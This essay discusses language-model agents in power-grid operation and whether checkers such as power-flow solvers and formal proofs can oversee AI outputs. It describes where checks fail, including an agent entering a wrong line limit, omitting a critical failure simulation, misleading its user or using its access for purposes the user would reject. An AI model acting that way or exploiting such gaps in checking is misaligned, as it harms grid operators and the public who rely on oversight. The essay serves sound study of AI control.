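Researchers have begun to connect language models to grid software, but such agents are still at an early stage, according to *Grid-Mind* (2026). The Grid-Mind system assesses requests to connect new power plants. It reads a request written in ordinary language, extracts the plant's location, capacity and type, and can run up to five tools in succession before it replies.

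A sensible rule in this field is to leave the calculations to conventional software. The tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes an agent that interprets the user's question and passes the power-flow calculation to an established solver. *VeraGrid-Agent* (2026) gives an example of why this helps. Asked about the losses in a local grid, a language model alone returned a wrong figure, while an agent that ran the solver returned the right one. This single example doesn't show how often either system is right.

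The solver makes the arithmetic reliable, but the agent still decides what to calculate. Suppose that on a hot day an operator asks for the cheapest dispatch at a load of 100 MW, with the town's line limited to 67 MW, and the agent enters the usual 70 MW limit. The solver correctly returns 70 MW from plant A and 30 MW from plant B. A check that uses the agent's input passes this dispatch, even though it puts 3 MW too much on the line. The check would catch the error if it took the limit from the operator's records instead. It therefore has to be independent of the agent's data as well as its calculations.

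With that precaution, an operator can treat a dispatch from a language model exactly like one from a small proxy. The agent's other actions have no comparable check. If it chooses which equipment failures to simulate, it can omit the one that matters even though every calculation it runs is correct. If it can edit the grid database, change relay settings or message plant operators, a power-flow calculation covers only the effects someone has modeled. An operator can restrict the agent to proposing dispatches, which makes it much easier to control but removes most of what distinguishes it from a proxy.

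### Outputs with a checker and conduct without one

On an optimistic reading, the method developed for the grid transfers to any output that has a checker, whatever produced it. AI-written proofs are the best evidence for this. The best result on DafnyBench rose from 68% to 92.7% although nobody had verified any of the language models. If AI keeps getting better at finding proofs and certificates, the size of the model that finds them won't matter, as long as checking them doesn't take too much compute.

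Engineers can also redesign a task so that a program can check its output. Lahiri describes a system in which AI translates the written standards for network messages into a formal language, and another tool turns each formal description into provably correct code for reading the messages. This has worked for 20 standard formats, including some used for internet addresses and encryption. Limiting a grid agent to proposing dispatches uses the same approach.

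A more pessimistic reading is that the hard part of AI safety lies where no checker exists. Many of the failures that remained after a successful proof support this reading because they were outside the specification, such as programs that ran too slowly, relays the equations omitted, or a condition nobody had written down. A general agent can fail in far more ways that a specification would not cover. For example, nobody has a formula for whether an agent has misled its user or used its access for a purpose the user would reject.

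Better methods for finding proofs don't remove this difficulty. Ammann expects that as AI produces more proofs, trust will concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. Her thesis for ARIA's programme also leaves open how much AI can help if it isn't reliable and aligned with its users' aims. An AI that helps write a specification could introduce an error that no later proof would reveal.

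On both readings, a checker catches the failures it covers. They differ on how much of the possible harm would pass through outputs that a checker can cover. Success rates on current benchmarks provide little evidence about this, because researchers built most of those benchmarks from tasks that already had a specification or could easily be given one.

Incident records from agents in real use would be more informative. For each incident, investigators could establish whether a check stopped the harmful output, the output passed because the specification was incomplete, or the agent acted in a way that no check covered. On the optimistic reading, checks would stop most attempts at serious harm. If most serious incidents instead involved actions that no check covered, the pessimistic reading would be right about where the danger lies.

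Researchers could also track how often verified outputs fail tests that the people who wrote the specification haven't seen. For Vempaty and colleagues' system, the rate is now 11% to 15% on small programming problems. If that rate approached zero on larger tasks in unfamiliar fields, it would be strong evidence for the optimistic reading. If it stayed the same while proof rates rose, the specification would be the limiting factor.

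A grid operator could run a third test in a simulated control room. One agent could act only by proposing dispatches to a checker, while another would have the wider permissions of a human operator. If the restricted agent did nearly all the useful work that the other did, grid operators could get most of the benefit without having to trust its conduct. If it did little more than an ordinary solver, they would face strong commercial pressure to grant the permissions that no checker covers.
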